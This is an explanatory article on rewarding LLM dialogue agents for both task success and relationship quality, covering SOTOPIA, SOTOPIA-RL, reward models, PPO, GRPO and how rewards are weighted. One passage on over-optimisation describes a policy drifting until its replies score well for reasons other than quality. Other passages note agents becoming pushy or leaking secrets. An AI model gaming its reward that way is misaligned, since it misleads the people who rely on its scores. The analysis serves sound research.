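# Rewarding dialogue agents for both task success and relationship quality

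## What are the two goals, and how does a reward train a dialogue agent?

A dialogue agent is a computer program that holds a conversation to get something done, such as booking a table, negotiating a price, helping a customer fix a fault or persuading a colleague to accept a plan. Most such agents now run on large language models, and developers shape their behaviour partly by reinforcement learning. The program produces replies, each reply or conversation receives a numerical score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers therefore have to decide what the score measures. For an agent that deals with people, it matters both whether the task got done and how the other person feels about the agent afterwards.

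Suppose an agent asks a teammate for a favour, explaining that it really needs the help, and the teammate replies that they wish they could but can't. *SOCIALRL* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) uses this exchange to show how task success and relationship quality can conflict. The agent can insist that the matter is important and the teammate must help, which may make the teammate more likely to help but damages the relationship. Or it can thank the teammate for being honest and do the work alone, which keeps the relationship friendly but gets no help. A tactful human colleague would probably try another reply, such as asking for ten minutes instead of an afternoon. Ideally, training would lead the agent to such replies, but whether it does depends a good deal on how the reward treats the two goals.

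### Task success and relationship quality

Task success is how fully the agent achieved the conversation's goal, such as a booking, an agreement or a correct answer. A restaurant reservation either exists or doesn't, but success in persuasion and bargaining comes in degrees. For example, a seller who hoped for $90 and got $85 has mostly succeeded.

Relationship quality is the other party's attitude towards the agent after the conversation. It covers trust, liking and willingness to continue, as rated by a person or a model. Several related things are easier to measure, so it is tempting to use them instead.

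Politeness is a property of the agent's wording, whereas relationship quality is an effect on someone else, so an agent can achieve one without the other. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in its instructions for people rating simulated conversations. Two characters both refuse to yield, and one stays respectful throughout but still annoys the other. Under the same instructions, a character who is too polite for the situation loses marks for believability rather than for relationship quality.

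Friendly gestures do not reliably improve the relationship either. Pecune et al. (2020), in *A framework to co-optimize task and social dialogue policies using Reinforcement Learning*, built a rule-based agent and a simulated user, and had crowdworkers write their sentences. Each conversation then received a single score for rapport, which is roughly how at ease the two were with each other. Rapport was higher when both sides tried to build it, or neither did, than when only one did. A reward that simply counted friendly remarks would create this mismatch by pushing the agent to make them to a user who only wanted an answer. Pecune et al. used the finding to design a social reward, and an agent that adapted to what its users wanted from the conversation did better than one that ignored it.

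Satisfaction with one reply is a subtler substitute for relationship quality, because the usual method of training chatbots measures something very like that satisfaction. Raters see two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. Lambert (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, in the standard version of this set-up, prompts come from a fixed dataset and the model's reply has no influence on the next prompt. But a relationship depends largely on what happens after each reply. A user may enjoy hearing that a bad plan is a good one, then trust the agent less once the plan has failed.

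The last signal is time spent using the product. Lambert lists page-view time, closing a tab and repeating a question among the signals that can stand in for a person's preferences without anyone examining how those signals behave once training relies on them. A customer who asks the same question four times spends longer with the agent than one who gets an answer and leaves, but probably likes it less.

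### Putting numbers on the two goals

Task success in a booking system can be measured with little more than a check of the booking. Measuring relationship quality has always required some kind of judge, and researchers have tried several. In work on telephone dialogue systems, trained experts rated the interaction quality of recorded calls from 1 to 5. Experts can apply one standard to every call, which callers cannot, but they have to infer how the caller felt from the recording. Their ratings also combine the caller's attitude with how smoothly the system ran. The rapport score of Pecune et al. measures the relationship more directly, but reduces a whole conversation to a single number.

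Much of the recent work uses two scales from SOTOPIA, the role-playing environment that Zhou and colleagues built. After each conversation, a judge scores each character from 0 to 10 on goal completion and from −5 to 5 on relationship. A goal score of 0 means minimal achievement, and 10 means complete achievement. A negative relationship score means that the conversation harmed the relationship, and 0 means that it had no effect.

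The instructions for human raters reserve the ends of the relationship scale for extreme outcomes. A 5 is for something like two strangers becoming best friends, and a −5 is for a relationship so badly destroyed that the two will never speak again. Just reaching an agreement earns 0 or 1. On a strict reading, most ordinary conversations should score near the middle, and a gain of one point is a large change.

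This scale differs from a pure measure of relationship quality in two ways. First, raters also consider whether the conversation affected the character's reputation or social status, which may have little to do with what the other party thinks. Second, the rating comes from an observer who reads the transcript. Nobody asks the other character whether they would deal with the agent again, and when a language model plays that character, it is unclear how informative the answer would be.

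### Inside SOTOPIA

In SOTOPIA, two characters meet in a situation they both know about, each with a goal hidden from the other. In one scenario, a seller is asking $100 for an antique chair. The buyer is told to aim for $80 and the seller for $90. Language models usually play both characters, but people can also take part. At each turn, a player may speak, make a gesture such as a smile, take a physical action, do nothing or leave. The conversation ends when someone leaves or after 20 turns, a limit Zhou and colleagues chose because people could finish most of the tasks within it.

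Each character has a profile with an occupation, personality traits, values and a secret. How much of it the other player sees depends on how well the characters know each other. Friends, relatives and romantic partners see everything except the secret. Acquaintances see a name, an occupation, pronouns and some public facts, and strangers see nothing. The profile matters for the trade-off because the same request needs different handling with different people. Zhou and colleagues give the example of asking a romantic partner to stop texting during a video call. An appeal to good manners may work on a partner who values conformity, while a caring partner may respond better to hearing how the texting makes the speaker feel.

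GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, wrote 40 characters and 90 scenarios, which the researchers corrected by hand. They assigned five pairs of characters to each scenario, making 450 tasks. GPT-4 also served as the judge, and its ratings tracked people's ratings more closely for the goal than for the relationship. It also scored believability, new knowledge gained, secrets kept, social rules observed and material benefit.

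Later papers report results on all 90 scenarios and on a harder subset. Zhou and colleagues defined the subset as 20 tasks, while Wang and colleagues describe it as 14 scenarios. A task is a scenario plus a pair of characters, so the counts are compatible if some of the 20 tasks shared a scenario. To decide which tasks were hard, Zhou and colleagues compared a high estimate of what any of their models could score on each task with a low estimate of what GPT-4 would score, and kept the tasks with the widest gaps. The subset therefore contains the tasks where a 2023 model had the most room to improve, which may not be the ones current models struggle with.

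On those tasks Zhou and colleagues also had people play against GPT-4 and against each other, without telling them who or what the partner was:

| Player | Partner | Goal (0 to 10) | Relationship (−5 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Human | 4.85 | 0.70 |
| Human | GPT-4 | 5.95 | 0.60 |
| Human | Human | 6.15 | 0.80 |

People achieved clearly more of their goals than GPT-4 did, and the relationship scores hardly differed. The transcripts suggest that people did better because they bargained more firmly. With a buying target of $454, GPT-4 sometimes opened at exactly $454, so any further haggling took the price above its target. People opened at $400 and often settled below $454. They also held out for their preferences where GPT-4 proposed a compromise. In this small sample (60 conversations in all), a firmer stance won more without visibly harming the relationship, so the two scales don't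 simply trade off against each other.

### Training a reward model

Scores like these are too slow and costly to collect for every reply a model produces in training, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, that takes a conversation and a candidate reply and returns a score. The reward model is usually a language model with a small added layer that turns its internal representation of the text into that score. Developers can train it on comparisons or on numbers.

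With comparisons, each example is a pair of replies to the same prompt, together with a record of which one the rater preferred. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies, the model gives the probability that a rater prefers A as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give A a 50% probability of being preferred, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the pairs. If the rater preferred A, the penalty is about 0.13 when the model scores A two points above B and about 2.13 when it scores A two points below. Training changes the scores much more in the second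 case.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. A reward model trained on pairs therefore has no natural zero, and its output cannot show that a reply was good in absolute terms. Similarly, Lambert notes that the preferred reply in the data is only the better of the two, and both may be wrong. For the teammate's refusal, a rater who saw only the pushy reply and the resigned one would have to choose between them, and the reward model would still learn from that choice.

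The alternative is to train the reward model on numeric labels, which suits SOTOPIA because its judge already produces numbers. *SOTOPIA-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) does this. The judge scores whole conversations, but the reward model has to score single utterances. So a language model reads the finished conversation and assigns each utterance a share of the credit between 0 and 1, and the researchers multiply that share by the conversation's score to get the label. In a conversation that scored 8 for its goal, an utterance with a share of 0.5 gets a label of 4. The shares need not add up to 1, since several utterances may each have been important. Training then minimises the squared difference between the reward model's output and the label.

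The labelling model is given the conversation including its ending, but the reward model has to make its prediction from the conversation so far. On the hard scenarios, an agent trained with labels made using the ending scored 7.81 for goal completion. When the labelling model was given only the preceding dialogue, the agent scored 6.69, slightly below the 6.76 of a model that had only learned to imitate example conversations. This is about what one would expect if the value of an utterance depends on what follows it, since an early remark that builds goodwill may have no visible effect until several turns later.

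An outcome reward is a single score for the whole conversation, and a process reward is a score for each turn. The procedure of Yu and colleagues turns an outcome reward into process rewards. Unlike comparisons, numeric labels record how large the judge thought a difference was, including any mistakes the judge made about its size.

### From scores to a changed agent

The model being trained is called the policy. Given the conversation so far, it assigns a probability to every possible reply. Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities to raise the expected reward, which is the average score over the replies the policy would produce. If nothing limits these changes, they tend to lead to over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure falls. This happens because a reward model is reliable only on text that resembles its training data, and a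 policy that changes far enough will eventually produce replies that score well for reasons other than quality.

The standard precaution is to charge the policy for moving away from its starting point. Training then maximises

expected reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. To estimate it, we sample replies from the current policy, subtract the natural logarithm of each reply's probability under the starting model from that under the policy, and average the differences. A reply that has become ten times as probable contributes a difference of about 2.3. The number β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized, so a larger β keeps the agent closer to the starting model and leaves it less room to increase its reward.

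Lambert reports that this penalty has become less common as developers have turned to training on problems with checkable answers, and that many such training runs omit it. That makes sense where a program can verify the result, as in mathematics. The case for some restraint is stronger when part of the reward stands for relationship quality, because no program can check whether the teammate still likes the agent.

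In each round of training, the policy produces replies and the reward model scores them. Each score is then compared with the score expected in that situation, because a 6 may be excellent in a difficult negotiation and poor in an easy one. Researchers call the difference the advantage. Training raises the probability of replies with a positive advantage and lowers that of replies with a negative one. The two most common algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the expected score.

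Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains an extra network, the value network, to predict the reward still to come from any point in a conversation. The advantage is essentially the reward that followed minus that prediction. PPO also limits the size of each update. In the version Wang and colleagues use, there is no further gain from raising a good reply's probability more than 20% above what it was when the policy produced the reply.

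Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the limit on step size and does without the value network. The policy writes several replies to the same prompt, and the group supplies the expectation:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Four replies with rewards of 2, 4, 4 and 6 have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of about 1.41, so their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Rewards of 3.9, 4, 4 and 4.1 give the same advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore magnifies small differences when the replies in a group have nearly equal rewards, a bias that Lambert also notes.

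The choice between PPO and GRPO matters more in a conversation than in a single exchange. Wang and colleagues prefer PPO because one conversation may reach a compromise at the fifth turn while another breaks down, so an average over whole conversations is a poor guide to what either could still achieve. Yu and colleagues use GRPO, but they split each conversation into separate turns and train on one reply at a time. If all the replies in a group answer the same conversation history, the objection mostly no longer applies. However, the policy never carries out a whole conversation during training, so all the information about later consequences has to come from the reward model.

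A reward model can also improve an agent's replies without further training. In best-of-N selection, the policy produces N candidate replies and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Researchers can plot each agent by its task success and relationship quality, regardless of how they obtained it. The Pareto front is the set of agents that no other agent beats on one measure without doing worse on the other.

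## Should each goal have its own reward model?

Training raises or lowers a reply's probability according to a single number, the advantage. If an agent has two goals, a person or a formula has to merge them before the policy update. Developers can merge them at several points, and their choice largely determines how many reward models they need.

### Where the goals can be merged

The two goals can be combined as early as the rater's own judgement. A rater who picks the better overall of two replies to the reluctant teammate has to decide how much goodwill to give up for a better chance of getting help. From many such choices, the reward model in effect learns a trade-off between the two goals, but nobody writes that trade-off down, and different raters may have weighed the goals differently.

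Developers can instead collect a label for each goal and average the labels before training a single reward model. Suppose one utterance scores 0.8 for task success and 0.2 for relationship quality, and another scores the reverse. With equal weights, both get a label of 0.5. The developer has explicitly chosen how much each goal counts, but the reward model gets no information about which goal an utterance served.

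With separate reward models, one scores task success, another scores relationship quality, and a formula then combines the two scores for each reply the policy produces. The usual formula is a weighted sum, but *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) derives a rule that favours replies likely to be good on every goal at once. For example, if the two goals are independent, a reply with a 90% chance of being good on one and a 50% chance on the other has a 45% chance of being good on both. A reply with a 70% chance on each has a 49% chance, so the rule favours it even though the percentages add up to 140 in both cases.

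The scores can also stay separate until the training update. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an overview of methods for building agents, lists a version in which the developer normalises each reward within the group of replies and then adds them, so neither reward's scale affects the result. Another option is to treat one goal as a limit. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), the policy maximises a helpfulness score while keeping its average harm score below a threshold. The penalty for harm grows when the policy exceeds the threshold and shrinks when it doesn't, so the weight between the goals changes during training. *Safe RLHF* also tested seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, and none improved both goals as well as the changing weight did.

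Finally, developers can train several agents with different rewards and merge them so that users can adjust the balance between goals later. *Merge and Guide* (2025) belongs to this line of work. Best-of-N selection also allows adjustment after training, since a developer can apply any mix of scores to the replies of an unchanged policy.

### The case for one model

One reward model is simpler to run than two. Training with PPO already requires memory for the policy, its starting version and a value network, and every extra reward model adds to that. Separate models also score on different scales. When the models are trained on comparisons, the size of a point depends on how consistently the raters chose, so one point from a relationship model may not equal one point from a task model.

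One argument for a single reward model is that the right balance between task success and relationship quality depends on the situation. Someone selling a sofa to a stranger can be blunter than someone asking a colleague to swap shifts, but a fixed weighted sum of separate scores weights the two goals the same way in both cases. A model that takes the whole situation as input and gives one overall score could in principle learn to vary the balance.

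Training on several goals together can also improve the scores. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) describes a network that produces both an overall preference score and scores for individual attributes. In one test, the researchers created the overall preferences by aggregating existing attribute scores. The joint network's average benchmark scores were still 5.5 and 6.3 points above those of a network trained on the attributes alone. The preferences added no new information, so the gain must have come from the training method. There is some evidence of a similar benefit during reinforcement learning. *Merge and Guide* reports that a policy trained on a single factuality reward drifted away from its starting model faster than policies trained on combined rewards, perhaps because one reward model's mistakes partly cancelled another's.

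The best-known precedent for using a single reward model is Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The researchers collected two sets of comparisons. In one, crowdworkers asked for help and chose the more helpful reply. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one. The researchers then trained one preference model, their name for a reward model, on both sets combined.

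They also varied the mixture in steps of 10%, keeping the total number of comparisons the same. Models trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other kind, usually preferring the wrong reply. Training on both kinds solved most of this, especially in large models. When the researchers raised the weight on harmlessness from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a 13-million-parameter model but by only 1.5% in a 52-billion-parameter one.

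Bai and colleagues suggest that the mixed model may first identify the kind of conversation, then score the reply accordingly. This is plausible for their data, because a request for help with a bank robbery looks different from a request for help with an essay. A negotiation offers no such cue, since a single sentence can affect both the price and the other person's goodwill. But task success and relationship quality may conflict less than helpfulness and harmlessness do. When Bai and colleagues mixed their data with comparisons of summaries, large models lost no accuracy on either. Mixing data seems to reduce accuracy mainly when the goals conflict.

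### The case for several models

Asking raters about one goal at a time appears to produce more consistent answers. In *Safe RLHF*, crowdworkers agreed with each other 69.00% of the time about which reply was more helpful and 66.53% of the time about which was safer. In similar labelling where raters gave only an overall preference, agreement was 61.65%. Some of the extra disagreement was presumably about how to weigh the two goals, and a reward model trained on overall preferences has to treat that disagreement as noise.

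The same researchers also trained an agent on the overall preferences. It became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than that of the agent with separate models. This suggests that separate models help but doesn't prove it, because the agent trained on overall preferences also lacked the moving penalty.

DeepMind took the idea of separate questions further in Sparrow, an agent that answers factual questions using web searches. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) divides good behaviour into 23 rules, such as not offering financial advice and not claiming to have feelings. In one task, raters chose the best of several replies. In another, they tried to make the agent break a particular rule, then reported whether it had. Raters agreed more on whether a dialogue broke any of the specific harm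 rules (0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) than on whether the same dialogue broke a single general rule about harm (0.37).

Sparrow's developers trained a preference model on the choices and a rule model on the reports. The rule model takes a dialogue and the text of a rule, and estimates the probability that the agent broke it. For reinforcement learning, they averaged the rule scores, normalised the average and the preference score separately, and added the two, along with small rewards for valid and concise replies. To choose among eight candidate replies, they used the same models but multiplied the scores, so that a reply with a very low score on either part would rarely win. With a single reward model, they would have had to train a new one to change the formula like this.

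Sparrow's models also used less memory than the same number of separate models would, because they all shared the first 64 layers of one language model. Those layers stayed fixed, and only the last 16 differed between models.

Meta made a similar choice for its chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) describes one reward model for helpfulness and one for safety, on the grounds that a single model might struggle when the goals conflict. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which each model agreed with the human rater:

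| Reward model | Helpfulness test set | Safety test set |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model | 63.2% | 62.8% |
| Safety model | 56.2% | 64.5% |

Each model did best on its own goal, but the helpfulness model was less than two points behind on safety, probably partly because its training data included safety comparisons. Helpfulness comparisons made up 10% of the safety model's data and improved its accuracy when both replies were safe. So the two models were not fully separate. Meta compared them with other developers' reward models rather than with one model trained on everything, so the results don't show that splitting the goals helped. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark of reward models, gives indirect support for Meta's reasoning. Among the ten best models it tested, those that ranked high on helpfulness tended to rank lower on harmlessness.

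Separate reward models seem especially useful for diagnosing problems in a dialogue agent that must both complete a task and maintain a relationship. If the agent becomes pushy, its developers can check whether the relationship model mistakenly gives pushy replies high scores or whether the task score outweighs the relationship score. They couldn't distinguish these causes from a single combined score.

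Separate reward models also let developers replace one part and keep the rest. In a booking system, a program can often verify task success, so the developer needs a learned model only for the relationship. A single model would have to learn to approximate a check that the program performs exactly. It would also mix a fairly reliable label with a less reliable one, because GPT-4's ratings in SOTOPIA tracked people's ratings better for the goal than for the relationship.

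However, separate models are only as distinct as their labels. If a judge tends to rate the relationship highly whenever the conversation ends in a deal, the relationship model will learn to do the same, and the two scores will partly measure the same thing.

### Recent designs

Many newer systems fall between one model and several. *IntelliAsk* (2026), which trains models to ask good research questions, uses one fixed language model with a small separate network, or head, for each criterion, and adds up the heads' scores. Together, the heads take up only 300 megabytes of memory. ArmoRM, a reward model described in the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), first learns to score several attributes, then learns a layer that combines the scores. Developers can still see the individual scores but don't have to choose the weights by hand.

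Another approach is to have a language model judge each reply against a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good reply. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated 7 to 20 criteria for each of their training prompts in medicine and science, then used the judge's scores as rewards in GRPO. They combined the criteria in two ways. In the explicit version, the judge decided whether the reply met each criterion, and a formula added up the results with weights such as 1.0 for essential criteria and 0.3 for optional ones. In the implicit version, the judge read all the criteria together and gave one score from 1 to 10.

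The implicit version did best overall. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed sums easier to interpret but hard to tune and sometimes "brittle". This fits the argument that a criterion's importance depends on context, because a judge can adjust for context while fixed weights stay the same.

Writing down the criteria helped even when a single judge combined them into one score. In a smaller experiment on health conversations, an agent trained on overall scores without a rubric reached 23.9% on the final test, compared with 32.0% with a rubric and 35.9% with a rubric based on expert-quality reference answers. Using the same criteria for every prompt worked less well than using criteria written for each prompt. For a social agent, this suggests that "maintain the relationship" may be too vague, and that something like "accept the refusal before suggesting an alternative" would work better. But the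 rubrics in these experiments covered the content of an answer rather than another person's attitude after several turns, so it is unclear how far the results apply to social agents.

Scoring the criteria separately also makes it easier to study how to combine the scores. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) scored each criterion with one language model and changed only the rule that combined the scores. A larger model that was not used in training then evaluated the resulting agents.

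### SOTOPIA-RL: one model trained on an average

SOTOPIA-RL, the method of Yu and colleagues, merges the goals in the labels. OpenAI's GPT-4o first played both characters in conversations from 100 scenarios. It then rated how much each utterance mattered for one dimension at a time, from 0 for no impact to 3 for significant impact. These ratings determine each utterance's share of the credit, which is used to compute its label. GPT-4o was told to rate importance, not quality, and, for the goal dimension, to give no more than 1 to anything said after the character had succeeded.

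The researchers used three dimensions: goal, relationship and knowledge, which covers new and important information that the character gained. They rescaled each dimension and took the average:

rescaled label = (label − lowest label) / (highest label − lowest label)

final label = (goal + relationship + knowledge) / 3

The rescaling is necessary because the goal and relationship scales cover different ranges. But it also removes the relationship label's natural zero, so the label for a harmless remark depends on how bad the worst remark in the data is.

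One reward model then learned to predict the final label from the conversation so far. The policy, which started from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, first learned to imitate GPT-4o's conversations, a step known as behaviour cloning. GRPO training followed, with 16 candidate replies for each prompt. For comparison, the researchers trained other agents in the same way on one dimension only. The table shows the results on the hard scenarios, with the imitation model as the partner and GPT-4o as the judge:

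| Reward used in training | Goal | Relationship | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.76 | 2.49 | 3.37 |
| Goal | 7.21 | 2.49 | 4.94 |
| Relationship | 7.24 | 3.61 | 4.92 |
| Knowledge | 6.93 | 2.56 | 6.06 |
| All three | 7.81 | 3.41 | 5.53 |

The goal reward improved the goal score but did not change the relationship score. The relationship reward improved the goal score just as much and raised the relationship score by more than a point. Combining all three rewards gave the best goal score, but a slightly lower relationship score than the relationship reward alone. The combined agent's lead over the goal-only agent in goal score was much smaller when people did the rating, and the combined reward model had no similar lead when the researchers used it only to choose among replies.

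The increase from 7.21 to 7.81 came with adding both relationship quality and knowledge to the task reward. Yu and colleagues did not train an agent on goal and relationship alone, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from each addition.

Adding more dimensions did not always help. When the researchers added believability as a fourth, equally weighted dimension, the goal score dropped to 6.30 and the relationship score to 2.16, both below the imitation model's scores. Even believability fell slightly, from 9.01 to 8.78. Yu and colleagues think that believability has little to do with achieving the goal and made the reward model harder to train. This can't fully explain the drop, since an agent trained on believability alone scored 6.93 for the goal. The believability labels may also have carried little information. The judge gave almost every agent about 9 out of 10,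 so the labels may mostly have reflected which utterances GPT-4o considered important.

The evidence on weights is also puzzling. The main text says that the choice of weights makes little difference, and gives this as the reason for using a simple average. An appendix reports that every unequal weighting made the results worse. On the hard scenarios, the scores were:

| Weights (goal : knowledge : relationship) | Goal | Knowledge | Relationship |
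|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 7.81 | 5.53 | 3.41 |
| 2 : 1 : 1 | 7.05 | 4.98 | 2.43 |
| 1 : 2 : 1 | 7.41 | 5.19 | 3.06 |
| 1 : 1 : 2 | 7.27 | 5.95 | 3.00 |

A drop from 7.81 to 7.05 is larger than the whole gain from adding the other two dimensions to the goal reward, so the appendix seems closer to the truth. Doubling the weight of a dimension also lowered the score on that same dimension in all three cases, although one would expect a heavier weight to raise it, if anything. The differences may therefore reflect unstable training or chance variation between runs more than the best balance between the goals.

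The combined agent also became worse at keeping secrets. SOTOPIA scores this from −10 to 0, and on the full set of scenarios the score fell from −0.09 for the imitation model to −0.61. None of the three agents trained on a single dimension declined this much. The combined agent used about 77 words per utterance, compared with 37 for the imitation model and 52 for the goal-only agent, so it had more opportunities to reveal a secret. The reward did not cover secrets, and neither would separate models for the same three dimensions. Separate models would make the problem easier to fix, however, because the developers could add one for secrets and leave the others unchanged.

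### One averaged model or several summed ones?

SOTOPIA-RL shows that the contents of a reward matter a great deal, but not whether each goal should have its own reward model, because its combined version is a single model trained on averaged labels. To test that, researchers would need to train a separate model on each of the same three sets of labels, add up the models' scores, and see whether the resulting agent behaves differently.

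In ideal conditions it wouldn't. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average label for each situation, and the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. If g, r and k are the rescaled labels for goal, relationship and knowledge, and E is the average over everything that might happen later in the conversation, then

E[(g + r + k) / 3] = (E[g] + E[r] + E[k]) / 3

The single model learns the left side, and averaging the outputs of three separate models gives the right side. With fixed weights, any difference between the two must come from limited data or imperfect training.

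This no longer holds if the developer wants to reward something other than a sum. Suppose a remark leads to success on both goals half the time and to failure on both the rest of the time. A single model trained on the product of the two labels (1 for success, 0 for failure) would learn to predict 0.5, the correct probability of succeeding at both. Separate models would each predict 0.5, and multiplying their scores would give 0.25, because separate scores don't capture the fact that the two successes tend to occur together.

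Controlled comparisons of the two designs are hard to find for agents with both a task and a relationship to manage, and the closest evidence is mixed. Glaese and colleagues used the same rule-by-rule labels, from 538 dialogues, to train two kinds of classifier. One learned from a merged label, which marked a dialogue as unsafe if it broke any rule. The other scored each rule separately, and the researchers took the highest score. The merged classifier scored a randomly chosen unsafe dialogue above a randomly chosen safe one 77% of the time, compared with 85% for the separate classifier. With half the training data, the gap widened to 69% against 81%. However, the separate classifier also read the text of each rule and used a different training method, so the gap may not be due only to when the rules were merged. The researchers also didn't train agents on the two classifiers to see whether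 the advantage carried over.

In mathematics, *DuaShepherd* (2025) found that a model trained on the product of two labels for each reasoning step did slightly worse than a model that learned the two labels separately. Gunjal and colleagues found the opposite in their rubric experiments, where a single overall judgement trained better agents than a sum of separate checks. Here too, the two versions also differed in another way, since the separate checks were yes-or-no decisions and the overall judgement used a ten-point scale.

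Without clear evidence that either design trains better agents, the choice depends mostly on what developers want to do with the scores. Separate models let developers change the weights without retraining a reward model, but this saves little compute if they must train a new policy for each weighting. In SOTOPIA-RL, training a reward model took about 20 GPU-hours (four processors for five hours), while training the policy took about 192. The four weightings in the table above needed four reward models, or about 80 GPU-hours, where three separate models would have needed about 60. Either way, training the four policies would have taken nearly 770. The advantage of separate models is much greater when the policy stays fixed, as in best-of-N selection, or when developers want to find out why an agent has started to annoy people.

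## What do the weights do when the two rewards are added?

The simplest way to combine a task score and a relationship score is a weighted sum, also called linear scalarisation:

combined reward = w × task score + (1 − w) × relationship score

The weights set how many points of relationship quality one point of task success is worth. When w is 0.5, a point of either adds the same reward. When w is 0.75, a task point is worth three relationship points, so training favours a pushier reply that gains one task point and loses two relationship points.

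The rate at which the agent trades one reward for the other also depends on their units. Suppose a booking agent earns 1 for a booking and 0 otherwise, while a judge scores the relationship from −5 to 5. With equal weights, a booking is worth one point on the judge's scale, so the agent could make up for losing it by being slightly friendlier. If the developer awards 10 for a booking and keeps the weights equal, a booking is worth as much as raising the relationship score from −5 to 5. A weight therefore means little without the scales of both scores. The range each score covers in practice also matters. If almost every conversation gets a relationship score between 0 and 1, the agent can gain very little from that term, even if the scale runs to 5.

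### Fitting the weights to users' ratings

Researchers working on telephone dialogue systems faced this problem in the 1990s. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed estimating the weights from users' own ratings. Their formula is

performance = α × N(κ) − Σ wᵢ × N(cᵢ)

Here κ measures task success. It compares the information that the agent and the user exchanged, such as a departure city, with what they should have exchanged, and corrects for matches expected by chance. κ is 1 for complete success and 0 for matches no better than chance. Each c is a cost, such as the number of utterances spent repairing misunderstandings. N converts every measure into standard deviations above or below its average, which puts counts, seconds and proportions on one scale. Users rate their satisfaction, and linear regression finds the weights that best predict those ratings.

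*PARADISE* illustrates the method with invented data from 16 users of two train-timetable agents. The regression gives a weight of 0.40 for task success, measured by κ, and 0.78 for repairs. In the original units, raising κ from 0.46 to 1 has about the same effect as avoiding ten repair utterances. The formula rates agent B higher even though agent A achieves more of the task (an average κ of 0.83, against 0.66), because A averages 27 repair utterances and B about 10.

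The next step was to use the formula as a reward. Walker, Fromer and Narayanan (1998), in *Learning Optimal Dialogue Strategies*, did this with ELVIS, an agent that read people their email over the phone. They fitted the formula to 232 conversations with real users and gave each finished conversation its predicted performance as a reward. A reinforcement learning algorithm then worked out which strategies led to high rewards, such as whether the system or the user should take the lead. In a later version, Walker (2000), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, used 219 conversations and obtained

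performance = 0.27 × completion + 0.54 × recognition − 0.09 × interruptions + 0.15 × rejections

Completion is whether users thought they had finished the task, and recognition is how well the system understood their speech. Six new users of the resulting agent were more satisfied than the users in the training conversations, where the system tried out different strategies.

This formula also shows why fitted weights can make a poor reward. It explains only 39% of the variation in satisfaction, so the reward misses most of what pleased or annoyed people. Rejections, where the system said it hadn't understood, have a positive weight, although users are unlikely to have enjoyed them. The recognition score already takes rejections into account, so the regression has probably split one effect between two related measures. That does little harm when predicting satisfaction, but a reward with this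 weight encourages the agent to reject more speech. The low weight on completion is also misleading, because most users completed their tasks with every version of ELVIS, and a regression can't detect the importance of something that hardly varies.

Fitted weights also don't carry over well from one system to another. When *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* applied the method to TOOT, a train-timetable agent, the best predictors were recognition, task success and elapsed time, which explained 55% of the variation. *PARADISE* had warned against applying a fitted formula to other agents or tasks.

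A more basic limitation of *PARADISE* is that task success counts only to the extent that it makes users more satisfied. A company that wants its agent to sell something cares about the sale for its own sake, so it needs a reward with separate terms for success and satisfaction.

### Moving the weight from satisfaction to success

Ultes and Maier (2021), in *Blending Task Success and User Satisfaction*, built such a reward for an agent that helps people find restaurants in Cambridge. A program played the user. It volunteered little information, and an error model distorted what the agent understood, at a rate of 15%, to imitate a noisy phone line. Satisfaction came from another program, which estimated interaction quality from 1 to 5. It had learned from experts' ratings of 200 real calls to a bus information line in Pittsburgh, and it usually came within one point of the experts' rating.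 The reward for a whole dialogue was

reward = w × 20 × success + (1 − w) × 5 × (interaction quality − 1) − number of turns

Success is 1 or 0, so both main terms run from 0 to 20 before weighting. When w is 0.2, success adds as much reward as one point of interaction quality. When w is 0.5, it adds as much as four points, the full range of the scale. Above 0.5, a successful dialogue always gets a higher reward than a failed one of the same length.

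Ultes and Maier trained five policies from different random starting points, each on 3,000 simulated dialogues. Each policy took the weights as an extra input, so they could test it at eleven weightings without retraining. These are the averages:

| Weight on success (w) | Success rate | Interaction quality (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.78 | 2.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 2.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 2.57 |
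| 0.3 | 0.83 | 2.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.85 | 2.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 2.28 |
| 0.6 | 0.88 | 2.34 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 2.26 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 2.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 2.08 |
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 1.96 |

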